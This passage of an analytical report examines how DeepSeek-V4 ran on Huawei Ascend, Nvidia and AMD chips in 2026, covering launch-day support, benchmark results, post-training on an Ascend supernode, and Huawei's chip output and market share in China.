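The Chinese news site 环球网 reported in *DeepSeek-V4正式发布 华为云实现首发适配* (2026) that Huawei Cloud was serving V4 Flash to customers through an API on 24 April and would add Pro within days. The software company Kingsoft Office and the security company 360 were among the businesses already using DeepSeek's new models through Huawei Cloud. Huawei Cloud had written more than ten fused operators for Ascend, each combining several steps of the model in one kernel.

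Nvidia likewise supported V4 on its own hardware. On its developer blog, it offered developers a hosted version to try and a container with the software needed to run the model on their own GPUs. It also pointed them to recipes for vLLM and SGLang.

### The 950PR, the 950DT and the supernode line

Reports linked V4 with different Huawei chips, partly because they addressed different questions. Before the release, reports collected by TrendForce said DeepSeek planned to deploy V4 on the 950PR, which was already on sale.

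The 950DT became prominent in June, when Shan and colleagues published an analysis of V4 on that chip. They examined a trace of Flash running on 16 950DTs. A trace records what each part of a chip is doing from moment to moment. The analysis shows that Huawei had working software for the 950DT, but not that DeepSeek's customers were using the chip in April, since Huawei did not plan to launch it until the fourth quarter. For their October article, Shan and Patel ran their own tests on a 950PR.

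Huawei made the broadest claim on release day. Besides supporting V4 on both chips, it said in its livestream that its entire supernode line was "fully adapted" to the model for inference, as Chow and Chen reported. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists support for the Ascend A2, A3 and 950 series. The A2 machines contain the 910B and the A3 machines the 910C, so the support extended to chips that Huawei's customers already owned. Huawei's claim was about which machines can run V4, and it is little evidence of which ones DeepSeek used.

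The older chips can't run V4 exactly as DeepSeek released it. Most of its weights are in the four-bit format FP4, and much of the rest uses FP8, neither of which the 910 series supports. For these chips, vLLM's guide *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* recommends a converted version of Flash that uses eight bits for both the weights and the data passing through the model.

"Fully adapted" also didn't mean that every feature worked. Huawei's first software package for the older machines needed a patch before Flash could properly call tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Ascend-SACT's *DeepSeek-V4 Flash Agentic 增强补丁* gives instructions for installing the patch and links to newer packages that include it. This mattered because DeepSeek was promoting V4 for agents, which depend on tools. On the first day, a developer could get answers from Flash on an older Ascend but couldn't build a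 reliable agent with it.

Three reports gave different versions of DeepSeek's remark about the second half of the year. Chow and Chen wrote that DeepSeek was waiting for 950PR supernodes. Yicai Global named the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which contains 950DTs according to Huawei's roadmap. Baptista wrote only of Ascend 950 supernodes, which could mean either.

### Other Chinese chips with launch-day support

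Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei also announced support for V4. According to TrendForce, Cambricon and Moore Threads supported both Pro and Flash on the first day. MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin and Alibaba's T-Head supported Flash. Hygon also announced support, but TrendForce did not specify which version.

Much of this work came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. It used its FlagOS software to run Flash on chips from at least eight makers, according to 环球网's *智源 FlagOS 完成 DeepSeek V4 多芯片适配 ,AI 算力适配获新突破*. The makers include Huawei, Nvidia and all the companies just mentioned except Cambricon. The academy replaced the CUDA operations with its own, which a compiler can translate for each chip.

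The academy also converted V4's four-bit and eight-bit numbers to 16-bit ones for chips that lack the shorter formats, which makes the model much larger. At two bytes per weight, Flash takes up 568 gigabytes, while a server with eight 64-gigabyte cards has only 512. The academy therefore had to find a way to split the model across more than eight cards.

The academy was still working on Pro when 环球网 reported this. Moore Threads had adapted V4 with the academy, so its support for Pro may have come slightly later than TrendForce's account suggests. These companies' announcements establish only that V4 ran on their chips. A buyer would also want to know how fast it ran and how many people it could serve at once.

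### Whether V4 came out "on Huawei first"

Nvidia and Huawei both supported V4 on launch day. Shan and colleagues write that Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN were the only two stacks that did, but their count seems to leave out the smaller Chinese chipmakers, and at least Cambricon had published working code. On Nvidia's GPUs, vLLM and SGLang could run Pro as soon as DeepSeek released it, though Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, could not.

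If DeepSeek gave Huawei several weeks' head start, as Reuters reported in February, Huawei used it to catch up with Nvidia. Even that was a large change. According to Shan and colleagues, CUDA was the only stack that worked on the first day when DeepSeek released V3 and R1.

Huang's main concern, that DeepSeek would design a model around Huawei's chips, has more support. Shan and colleagues write that DeepSeek designed V4 partly with inference on Ascends in mind. DeepSeek also wrote most of its kernels in the portable language TileLang. V4's compressed attention reduces the data a chip has to fetch for each token, which especially helps Huawei's 950PR because its memory is slow.

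But none of these choices makes V4 worse on Nvidia's chips, and its lower memory use helps there too. DeepSeek made sure its TileLang kernels could reproduce the results of CUDA code exactly, and it gave outsiders its CUDA kernel months before the Ascend versions. This suggests that DeepSeek was not trying to put American hardware at a disadvantage.

V4 therefore came out on both Nvidia's and Huawei's stacks at once, and the outcome Huang had warned about did not happen that day. *DeepSeek unveils new AI model adapted for Huawei chips* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, described DeepSeek as "adding support" for Chinese chips, which is more accurate than talk of a break with Nvidia. He Hui, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Reuters that the release was "a big deal" because it showed that leading Chinese models could run on Chinese hardware. Lian Jye Su, also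 an analyst at Omdia, told Baptista that Huawei still trailed Nvidia technologically and that moving developers away from Nvidia's ecosystem remained hard.

The release removed one obstacle to Huang's scenario. Developers will prefer Huawei's stack only if its software is ready when an important model with unfamiliar operations appears, and it was ready when V4 was released.

### How investors and Nvidia responded

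Investors treated V4 as good news for Chinese chip manufacturing. Reuters reported that shares in SMIC rose 10% and those in Hua Hong, another Chinese contract chipmaker, rose 15%. Shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, each fell 9%. Nvidia's shares were flat before the American market opened.

Several things could explain why Nvidia's shares did not fall as they did after R1. The press had been reporting V4's support for Huawei's chips for three weeks, so the news was hardly a surprise. Nvidia was also selling very little in China by then and had more demand elsewhere than it could meet. If Huang is right, the damage would come years later, through sales in other countries, and a flat share price on one morning is almost no evidence for or against that.

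Reuters' launch-day story quoted Huang's "horrible outcome" remark from the podcast and included no new comment from him. On its developer blog, Nvidia welcomed V4 and promoted Blackwell for running it, without mentioning Huawei. Nvidia wrote that businesses were shifting their attention "from model selection to infrastructure strategy" as open models reached the frontier. This was close to Huang's hope in March that the American stack would be ready for Chinese open models.

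## How V4 performed on Huawei, Nvidia and AMD chips

Huang's argument holds only if a model tuned for one stack runs worse on the others. V4's release let outsiders check this, because the model's new operations needed new kernels on every stack and SemiAnalysis timed V4 on several chips from the first day.

### How V4's expert layers are split across chips

Each expert layer of V4 Flash has 256 experts. The model sends each token to six of them and to one expert that all tokens share, according to *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)*, a guide from the cloud-software company Alauda. As with R1, operators usually spread the experts over many chips, a method called expert parallelism.

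DeepSeek's technical report divides the work of one layer into four stages:

1. Dispatch: each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts.
2. Linear-1: each expert multiplies the tokens it receives by two of its matrices.
3. Linear-2: the expert multiplies the result by its third matrix, which brings it back to its original size.
4. Combine: the experts' results travel back to the token's own chip, which adds them up.

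Dispatch and combine use the links between chips, while the two matrix stages, Linear-1 and Linear-2, use the arithmetic units. If a chip runs the stages one after another, its arithmetic units are idle while data moves between chips. An earlier method, Comet, overlapped dispatch with Linear-1, and Linear-2 with combine, but every expert had to finish the first pair of stages before any could start the second.

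DeepSeek removed that wait by splitting the experts into small groups, which it calls waves. A chip starts calculating as soon as all the tokens for one wave have arrived. While it calculates, the links bring in tokens for the next wave and carry away results from finished experts. One large kernel runs the whole process.

Suppose a layer needs 100 microseconds of arithmetic and 92 of communication. Done one after the other, they take 192 microseconds. If the work is split into eight equal waves, the arithmetic units wait only for the first wave's tokens to arrive and the last wave's results to leave. That wait is an eighth of the communication time, or about 12 microseconds, so the layer takes 112 microseconds and runs 1.7 times as fast. These proportions are realistic, since DeepSeek put the theoretical gain for Flash at 1.92 times, and Shan and colleagues point out that a simple kernel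 must therefore spend nearly half its time on communication.

DeepSeek measured a speedup of 1.50 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference, and up to 1.96 times for jobs where quick responses matter most, compared with well-tuned code that ran the stages as separate kernels. DeepSeek gave one range for Nvidia GPUs and Ascends together, so it isn't clear whether Huawei's chips gained as much as Nvidia's.

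### How fast the links have to be

Computation can hide communication only if the communication takes no longer. Let *C* be a chip's arithmetic speed and *B* the bandwidth of its links. If a layer needs *V*<sub>comp</sub> operations and has to move *V*<sub>comm</sub> bytes, the condition is

$$\frac{V_{\text{comm}}}{B} \le \frac{V_{\text{comp}}}{C} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{C}{B} \le \frac{V_{\text{comp}}}{V_{\text{comm}}}$$

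DeepSeek works this out for one token and one expert. Let *h* be the number of values that represent a token and *d* the width of the expert's inner layer. The expert has three matrices of *h* × *d* weights, and each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, which makes 6*hd* operations. Dispatch sends *h* values at one byte each and combine returns *h* values at two bytes each, which makes 3*h* bytes. For V4 Pro, *d* is 3,072, so

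$$\frac{C}{B} \le \frac{6hd}{3h} = 2d = 6144 \text{ operations per byte}$$

The token's size *h* cancels out, so only the width of the experts matters. In Pro, *h* is 7,168, and each expert does about 132 million operations on a token for every 21,504 bytes that cross the links, or 6,144 operations per byte. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second (1,000 TFLOPS) therefore needs about 163 GB/s of bandwidth (10<sup>15</sup> / 6,144 bytes per second).

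The table applies the condition to the specifications given earlier. A chip sends about as much as it receives, so the last column uses half of the two-way figure. According to DeepSeek, current chips multiply FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8, so FP8 speed is the right one to use even though Pro's expert weights are in FP4.

| Chip | FP8 speed (TFLOPS) | Bandwidth V4 Pro needs (GB/s) | Bandwidth in each direction (GB/s) |
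|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (fastest version) | 1,034 | 168 | 1,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 48 | 450 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 322 | 450 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 732 | 900 |

All four chips meet the condition. The 950DT has about six times the bandwidth it needs and the B200 only 1.2 times, but chips rarely reach their full arithmetic speed, so the real margins are larger. These figures apply only to chips connected by the fast links inside a supernode or one of Nvidia's servers or racks. An ordinary data-centre network typically gives each GPU 50 to 100 GB/s, far too little for a B200. The condition also leaves out the fixed delay of each message, which matters when a chip is serving few users.

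The formula also shows how a developer could build a model that did favour Huawei. Relative to its arithmetic speed, the 950DT has about five times the link bandwidth of a B200. If DeepSeek had given Pro much narrower experts, with a *d* of 1,000, the limit would fall to 2,000 operations per byte. A 950DT would then need about 520 GB/s, well below what it has. A B200 would need 2,250 GB/s, two and a half times what it has, and Nvidia's engineers could not make up the difference with better kernels.

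Pro's experts are wide enough for both chips. Flash comes a little closer to favouring Huawei. Its total size implies a *d* of about 2,048, so a B200 at full speed would need 1,100 GB/s but has only 900. At 80% of its peak speed, 900 GB/s would be enough. DeepSeek also advised chip designers that bandwidth beyond the balance point brings diminishing returns, which weakens the case for Huawei's 950, since fast links are its main advantage.

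V4 also doesn't have to run with expert parallelism. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes how engineers tuned Pro for Nvidia's H20. To process prompts, they used tensor parallelism, which splits every expert into slices and gives each chip one slice of each expert. To serve many users at once, they used expert parallelism across 32 GPUs. The same weights work with either arrangement, so each stack's engineers can choose the one that suits their hardware.

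### How CANN runs V4 on the Ascend 950DT

Like earlier Ascends, the 950 has separate matrix and vector cores. The matrix cores do the large multiplications in the experts and in attention, and the vector cores do the steps in between, such as normalising values or converting them to another format. The 950PR that Shan and Patel tested has 28 matrix cores and 56 vector cores, two for each matrix core. Their timings support the vector core count. A memory test took 182 nanoseconds when they spread it over 56 blocks of work, but 391 nanoseconds with 64 blocks, because the extra blocks had to wait for a free vector core.

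According to Shan and colleagues, each kind of core can load its own program and run independently. CANN can therefore run a matrix-heavy step and a vector-heavy step at the same time, if it divides the cores sensibly between them.

Sparse attention makes that division harder because users' texts differ in length. If one user sent 2,000 tokens and another sent 900,000, an even split by user would leave some cores idle while others were still working. A small general-purpose processor on the 950DT chip, the AI CPU, works out how to balance the work. It does this once per pass through the model, and the attention kernels in later layers reuse the plan. FlashInfer, a kernel library for Nvidia GPUs, makes a similar plan on the server's main processor. Planning on the chip avoids a round trip to the server's processor.

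A separate communication engine moves data between chips and can add up numbers from several chips along the way. Earlier Ascend chips sent this work through the AI CPU. With the new engine, the matrix and vector cores can keep calculating while data moves.

CANN also has fused operators that combine communication and computation in one kernel. Huawei introduced these in 2024, and V4 uses one for the dispatch step and another for the combine step. They serve much the same purpose as DeepSeek's wave scheme, although DeepSeek's kernel covers the whole layer.

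CANN then places operations in queues called streams. Operations within a stream run in order, but different streams can run at the same time. In the trace of Flash on 16 950DTs, the shared expert runs entirely while the chips run the other experts, so it adds no time. The same is true of the planning on the AI CPU. Shan and colleagues concluded that Ascend had "working, optimized inference infrastructure" for V4 on launch day.

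The trace is good evidence of careful engineering, but it doesn't give the chip's speed in tokens per second. Huawei's launch-day benchmarks give the time per step and leave users to work out their own speed. V4 contains a small extra module that predicts the next few tokens. The main model then checks the predictions in a single step and keeps the correct ones, so its speed depends on how predictable the text is. If a step took 30 milliseconds, a user who got 2.5 tokens per step would see 83 tokens per second, and one who got 1.5 would see 50. Shan and colleagues call reporting the time per step an elegant way to compare performance. It is fairer than quoting the best case, but it makes the figures hard to compare with Nvidia's.

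### Nvidia and AMD chips from launch to day 43

SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark called InferenceX, which *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes as continuous tests across hundreds of chips with popular open-source software. For V4, Shan and colleagues used whatever software and settings were public on each day, however badly they worked, and repeated the tests until 6 June, day 43. They varied the number of simultaneous users and recorded each GPU's total output and the speed each user got. A GPU that serves more users at once produces more tokens in total but answers each user more slowly.

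Pro worked on Nvidia's GPUs through vLLM and SGLang as soon as DeepSeek released it, in most cases without major problems. Nvidia and the vLLM developers quickly published settings for the GB200, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, that have some GPUs process prompts while others generate answers. At low speeds per user, the rack delivered up to five times the output of a B200 server.

SGLang's developers worked with DeepSeek before the launch. LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, thanks DeepSeek in *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* for the collaboration. So even if DeepSeek kept V4 from Nvidia, as Reuters reported in February, people who write software for Nvidia's chips were able to prepare for it.

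LMSYS also measured V4's speed on long texts on Nvidia's chips. With one user at a time, Pro on eight B200s generated 199 tokens per second after a 4,000-token text and 180 after a 900,000-token one. Flash on four H200s slowed from 266 to 240. These small slowdowns show that V4's compressed attention, which reduces the load on Huawei's slower memory, also works very well on Nvidia's chips. The figures can't be used to rank the B200 and H200, because the two chips ran different models.

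For more than a week, TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own engine, ran Pro on its default settings without crashing but produced nonsense. One of its kernels was written for tokens with 4,096 values, as in Flash, but Pro uses 7,168. A check in the code had caught the mismatch and stopped with an error, but Nvidia's engineers removed the check without making the kernel handle the larger size. SemiAnalysis' engineers found the cause and wrote the fix.

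AMD's MI355X performed much worse on launch day, giving each user one or two tokens per second, far below reading speed. The chip could not yet use V4's FP4 weights, so it ran a larger FP8 version, and much of the work ran on generic code. AMD's own engine, ATOM, could serve only one user at a time.

By day 26, AMD's engineers had raised the MI355X's throughput more than a hundredfold. The first round of fixes brought the largest percentage gain. The engineers then got the FP4 weights working and wrote proper kernels for attention and for the connections between layers, and the MI355X overtook the H200 in some settings. The hardware hadn't changed, so the software had limited the chip to at most 1% of its potential speed on launch day.

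V4 also became much faster on Nvidia's chips, even though Nvidia's stack had worked best at launch. At 50 tokens per second per user, a B200 data centre running vLLM produced 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt at launch and nearly 500,000 by 5 June. Shan and colleagues count 2.17 kilowatts for each GPU, so a B200 went from about 650 tokens per second to almost 1,100. The B300 became three times as fast in less than a week, partly because SGLang adopted DeepSeek's wave kernel.

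The best result in June came from the GB300, the successor to the GB200. Shan and colleagues put its cost at $0.156 per million output tokens. They assumed prompts of 8,000 tokens, answers of 1,000 tokens, 50 tokens per second for each user, and use of the module that guesses tokens ahead. The figure covers the estimated cost of owning and running the hardware, so it isn't comparable with the $3.48 DeepSeek charged for Pro's output.

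The GB300's advantage comes mostly from the fast links among its 72 GPUs. Operators can spread V4's experts across many of them, so each GPU reads fewer weights for every token it produces. B200s come in servers of eight, and spreading the experts across more than one server means sending their data over a slower network.

AMD had not fully caught up by August. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, a test based on the long, multi-step tasks AI agents carry out, found that AMD's MI355X fell behind Nvidia's B200 when serving many users. The MI355X has 1.5 times as much memory, so SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to kernels AMD had not yet optimised. AMD's engineers fixed the worst of the problem within a month, but the rest took much longer.

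### How the Ascend 950 compares with Nvidia's chips

In June, Shan and colleagues promised to compare V4 on Huawei's chips and Nvidia's H200 and B200, using the same tests. In their October article, Shan and Patel instead set out to cover the 950PR's arithmetic and memory, DeepSeek's new software for Ascend, and a profile of V4.1 Flash. The closest thing to the promised comparison came from DeepSeek.

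DeepSeek published performance charts for V4.1 Flash on the 950DT and the B200 alongside its inference code. A contributor to the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) read the values off the charts for the article *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* ("The hardware gap is 5.7 times, the measured gap only 2.7"). DeepSeek used the same settings for both chips. It spread the experts over 64 chips and gave each user a context of 130,000 tokens. The speeds per user in the table are the output divided by the number of users.

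| Users per chip | 950DT output (tokens/s) | B200 output (tokens/s) | 950DT as share of B200 | Speed per user, 950DT / B200 (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% | 338 / 363 |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 84% | 294 / 350 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% | 213 / 328 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% | 131 / 280 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% | 71 / 186 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% | 39 / 108 |

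The article concludes that the gap depends on how busy the chips are. With eight users each, neither is heavily loaded, and the Ascend produces almost as much as the other chip. With 256 users each, it produces little more than a third as much.

But comparing the chips at equal numbers of users overstates the 950DT's relative performance, because the B200's users get faster answers. An operator is more likely to choose a speed and then serve as many users as possible on each chip. At 131 tokens per second for each user, a 950DT serves 64 users and produces 8,400 tokens per second in total. A B200 at that speed serves about 200 users and produces roughly 26,500, so the 950DT's output is 32% of the B200's. The figure is 31% at 213 tokens per second and 30% at 294, so at each of these speeds one B200 produces about as much as three 950DTs.

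In the charts, the 950DT processes prompts at about 37% of the B200's speed, regardless of batch size. That is twice what the specifications suggest, since this version of the 950DT has only 18% of the B200's FP8 speed. The article's inference that the B200 is not fully busy in this test either is plausible.

These figures come from one person's reading of a chart and are for V4.1 Flash, not V4. DeepSeek also has an interest in making the Ascend look good, but it tuned the code for both chips itself, so poor optimisation didn't reduce either result much. An outside estimate in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* roughly agrees, putting one B300, a somewhat faster chip than the B200, as equal to three to five Ascends for inference. It warns that the Nvidia figures it relied on came from shorter prompts and software optimised for Nvidia's chips.

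By the rule given earlier, a buyer who could get either chip would choose the 950DT only if it sold for less than about a third of the B200's price, before counting electricity. Nvidia can't legally sell the B200 in China, so the comparison matters more in the countries where Huang fears that Huawei will win customers.

DeepSeek also published figures from its live service on 1 December. *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese portal ifeng, reports them for V4.1 Flash on 950DTs. The average prompt was 98,440 tokens long, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then got 137.9 tokens per second. The wait was short partly because the system had already processed 97.2% of the prompt text in earlier requests and stored the results, so the chips had to process only about 2,750 new tokens per request on average.

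In *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, Faisal (2026) adds that the figures cover two hours and that DeepSeek published a faster time, 205 milliseconds, for an unnamed rival system. Few users would notice a difference of 72 milliseconds. The live figures show that a large public service can run well on Huawei's chips, though an operator needs about three of them to replace each B200.

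V4 ran less smoothly on the older Ascend chips. SGLang's guide to Flash includes settings for 910C machines with a target of 50 milliseconds per token, or 20 tokens per second. Alauda ran a compressed version of Flash on eight 910B4 chips with 32 gigabytes of memory each, but had to switch off one feature because a bug in it crashed long runs.

### Post-training V4 on an Ascend supernode

Training is a harder test of a stack than inference. In June, the Shenzhen government announced that a team had post-trained Pro on Ascend 910Cs, but Tom's Hardware objected that the claim had no benchmarks. On 22 July, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute published benchmarks in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on post-training V4 on Huawei's 384-chip supernode.

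The paper's main measure is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' theoretical arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own calculations. The team's changes raised Pro's MFU from 11.67%, with the open-source settings they started from, to 34.22%. On a 910C, which has a peak of about 800 TFLOPS, that is a rise from roughly 90 to 270 TFLOPS. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3 405B on Nvidia's H100s, but Llama doesn't use mixture-of-experts or sparse attention and is easier to train efficiently.

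The team first profiled one training step and found that communication took 52% of the time, but exchanging tokens between experts accounted for only 7.6%. The supernode's fast links had largely solved the problem that DeepSeek's wave scheme addresses. Most of the communication time went to combining results from chips that shared a matrix or a batch of data, and to passing work from one group of layers to the next.

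V4's sparse attention was the main computing bottleneck. Its kernels took about a quarter of the computing time, more than the two largest matrix-multiplication kernels combined. The slowest, which handles attention's backward pass during training, took 17% of the computing time, but its arithmetic units were busy for less than a tenth of that. The rest was spent finding and moving scattered data.

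Smaller kernels also wasted time. A single step launched 206,503 of them, many only to convert or copy numbers, because no one had written a fused Ascend kernel for those parts of V4.

The team split the attention layers over fewer chips, rearranged the work so that data moved while the chips were calculating, and merged chains of small kernels into larger ones. It also built an AI agent, AuraKernel, that rewrites a kernel, checks that its output is still correct, times it on a real Ascend chip and tries again. AuraKernel made the backward attention kernel up to 1.24 times as fast and sped up 14 simpler operations by an average of 2.06 times.

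The team also taught V4 to solve planning problems, such as scheduling and transport, and Pro's average score on four benchmarks rose from 70.16% to 77.33%. This is solid evidence that the 910C can post-train a very large model at a respectable speed. Pre-training takes far more computing and remains harder.

### What it costs to switch stacks

V4's record on these chips supports part of Huang's premise. Pro was unusable on AMD's chips on launch day, so an American stack, though not Nvidia's, performed badly in the "out of the box" situation Huang described to Patel.

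The performance penalty mostly came from missing kernels, and it shrank quickly once skilled engineers wrote them. AMD achieved its hundredfold gain in less than four weeks. The Shenzhen team almost tripled its training speed on a previous-generation Ascend chip by improving the software. In both cases, V4's new attention mechanism caused much of the trouble, while ordinary matrix multiplication already ran well. The penalty for switching chips is therefore largest when a new model design appears, and it shrinks as each chip's software libraries add support for that design.

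DeepSeek worked closely with Huawei and had every reason to get the most out of the 950DT, but even after tuning, a B200 did about three times as much. Better software at launch could make up for a gap that large for a few weeks, as it would have against AMD. To make up for it permanently, a model's design would have to slow Nvidia's chips in a way that better kernels can't fix, such as by using experts too narrow for Nvidia's links.

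Some of the work done for one stack also carries over to another. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reported that in October DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models, which runs on both companies' chips. According to 凤凰网科技, DeepSeek plans to publish the inference code for its future models in DeepInfer too. If it does, moving between Nvidia and Huawei will become easier.

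As Mowshowitz expected, Nvidia is also tuning the model so that its customers don't have to. Its deployment guide for the B200 uses a version of Flash that Nvidia converted to its own four-bit format.

For now, buyers who want to run DeepSeek's models on Ascend need more than the code DeepSeek released in December. Faisal notes that it leaves out the system that stores earlier results, the software that balances users across groups of chips, and the software that assigns prompts and answers to separate machines. DeepSeek's own service relies on stored results to keep waiting times short. Other companies will have to build these parts or get them from Huawei or an open-source engine before they can match DeepSeek's results on the same chips.

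## Huawei's chip supply and the use of its stack in China and abroad

Developers can use Huawei's software only if they can get Huawei's chips, and in 2026 the company could not make enough even for its customers in China. Huang's prediction can come true only if Huawei wins its home market and then has chips left over for other countries.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output are similar. In May 2025, an analyst at Mizuho Securities predicted that Huawei would ship 700,000 Ascend chips that year, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend production ramp* puts the total at 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024, and Epoch AI puts it at 800,000. Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025.

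Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, compared with 5.9 million Nvidia chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei also expected to ship 1.5 million. Half of them, or 750,000, are 950PRs. People familiar with Huawei's plans gave the same number of 950PRs, according to *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips*, an April Reuters story republished by Newswav.

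Some reports count dies instead of chips, which makes Huawei's output look larger. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including those for about 600,000 910Cs. Each 910C contains two dies, so the 910Cs would use about 1.2 million of them, and the plan amounted to a million chips at most.

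Huang has spoken of "millions" of Huawei chips. By these estimates, Huawei has never made two million in a year, though its output from 2024 to 2026 totals about 2.8 million. "Millions" would also fit 2026 alone if he meant dies, since the 950 also has two dies per chip.

Before Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, Nvidia warned the US government in a document that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". The Wire China, which reviewed the document, notes that Nvidia gave no timeframe and didn't mention the difference in performance between the two companies' chips.

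### Huawei's output in Nvidia's terms

To account for that difference, Epoch AI converts both companies' output into H100s, the Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. It divides each chip's FP8 speed by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS. The 910C has no FP8 mode, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 TFLOPS. The table applies this method to Epoch AI's production estimates for 2026, using Xu's announced speeds of 1,000 TFLOPS for both versions of the 950 and about 780 for the 910C.

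| Chip | Chips made in 2026 | H100s per chip | Total in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.505 | 162,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.789 | 339,000 |
| All Ascends | 1,500,000 | 0.587 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have as much computing power as 23 million H100s. Huawei therefore makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but its chips provide less than 4% as much total computing power.

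These figures compare the chips' specified speeds. In DeepSeek's tests of V4.1 Flash, the 950DT performed better relative to the B200 than its specifications suggest, but even if Huawei's total were doubled, it would be less than 8% of Nvidia's.

### Why Huawei can't make more

A chip factory prints many copies of a die on each silicon wafer and throws away those with a serious defect. If there are *D* defects per square millimetre, scattered at random, the share of good dies with an area of *A* square millimetres is about

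$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the dies are good for a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. At the same defect density, about 18% of dies the size of the 910C's would be good, and 35% of dies the size of the 950's. More of the smaller 950 dies also fit on a wafer, so Huawei would get more than three times as many good dies per wafer as with the 910C. Mizuho estimated a higher yield for the 910C in 2025, at around 30%.

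Low yields make the chips expensive, but they probably don't explain the shortage. At a yield of 35%, a standard 300-millimetre wafer produces about 50 good dies, enough for 25 chips. Huawei would then need about 3,500 wafers a month for all the 950s in the table, before any losses in packaging. SemiAnalysis conservatively expects SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced processes in 2026. Even if the yield were half as high, Huawei would need only about an eighth of that capacity.

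High-bandwidth memory is much scarcer. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it from foreign makers before the American controls of December 2024 took effect. A 910C needs eight stacks, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, was only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory in quantity that year. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese suppliers made enough for 240,000 950DTs, and that smuggled memory was enough for another 80,000. The smuggling estimate is speculative because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. The 950PR avoids the problem by using slower memory.

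SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to expand from 30,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028, though Cambricon, Alibaba and other chip designers will want a share. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Epoch AI expects it would make chips equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2028. That is barely more than in 2026, when Huawei could still use the foreign stockpile and the 950PR's slower memory, and about 1% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

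### Nvidia's and Huawei's shares of the Chinese market

Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in China. Huang put Nvidia's share there at zero in October 2025, but analysts describe a slower change. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives estimates by the brokerage Bernstein, and Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) gives TrendForce's.

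| Who estimates | Whose share | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | Nvidia | about 40% | about 8% |
| Bernstein | Huawei | about 40% | about 50% |
| TrendForce | Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers | 34% | 21% |
| TrendForce | Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese suppliers | 46% | 56% |
| TrendForce | Chips that Chinese internet companies design themselves | 20% | 23% |

Huang's figure of zero probably describes Nvidia's sales at the time he spoke, while Bernstein's 40% covers the whole year, including the months before Washington stopped sales of the H20. TrendForce's 2026 figure for the foreign share is higher than Bernstein's figure for Nvidia, perhaps because TrendForce includes AMD and measures the AI server market.

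According to ServerNews' Russian report *Глава Huawei* ("Head of Huawei", 2026), Xu made a similar claim in late September 2026. He said that market shares in China are hard to establish, but that by Huawei's data Ascend was outselling Nvidia.

ServerNews adds that Nvidia had begun sending small batches of H200s to China, and that these brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Even that might be large compared with Huawei's AI chip revenue. Nvidia had forecast total revenue of about $91 billion for the quarter. If data centres accounted for nine tenths of it, as in the previous financial year, 1% would be about $800 million. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which averages $3 billion a quarter.

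### Orders after V4 and pressure from Beijing

Within days of V4's release, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent asked Huawei about adding to their earlier orders for the 950, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek V4 triggers scramble for Huawei AI chips* (2026). *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that customers had bought up the older 910C as well.

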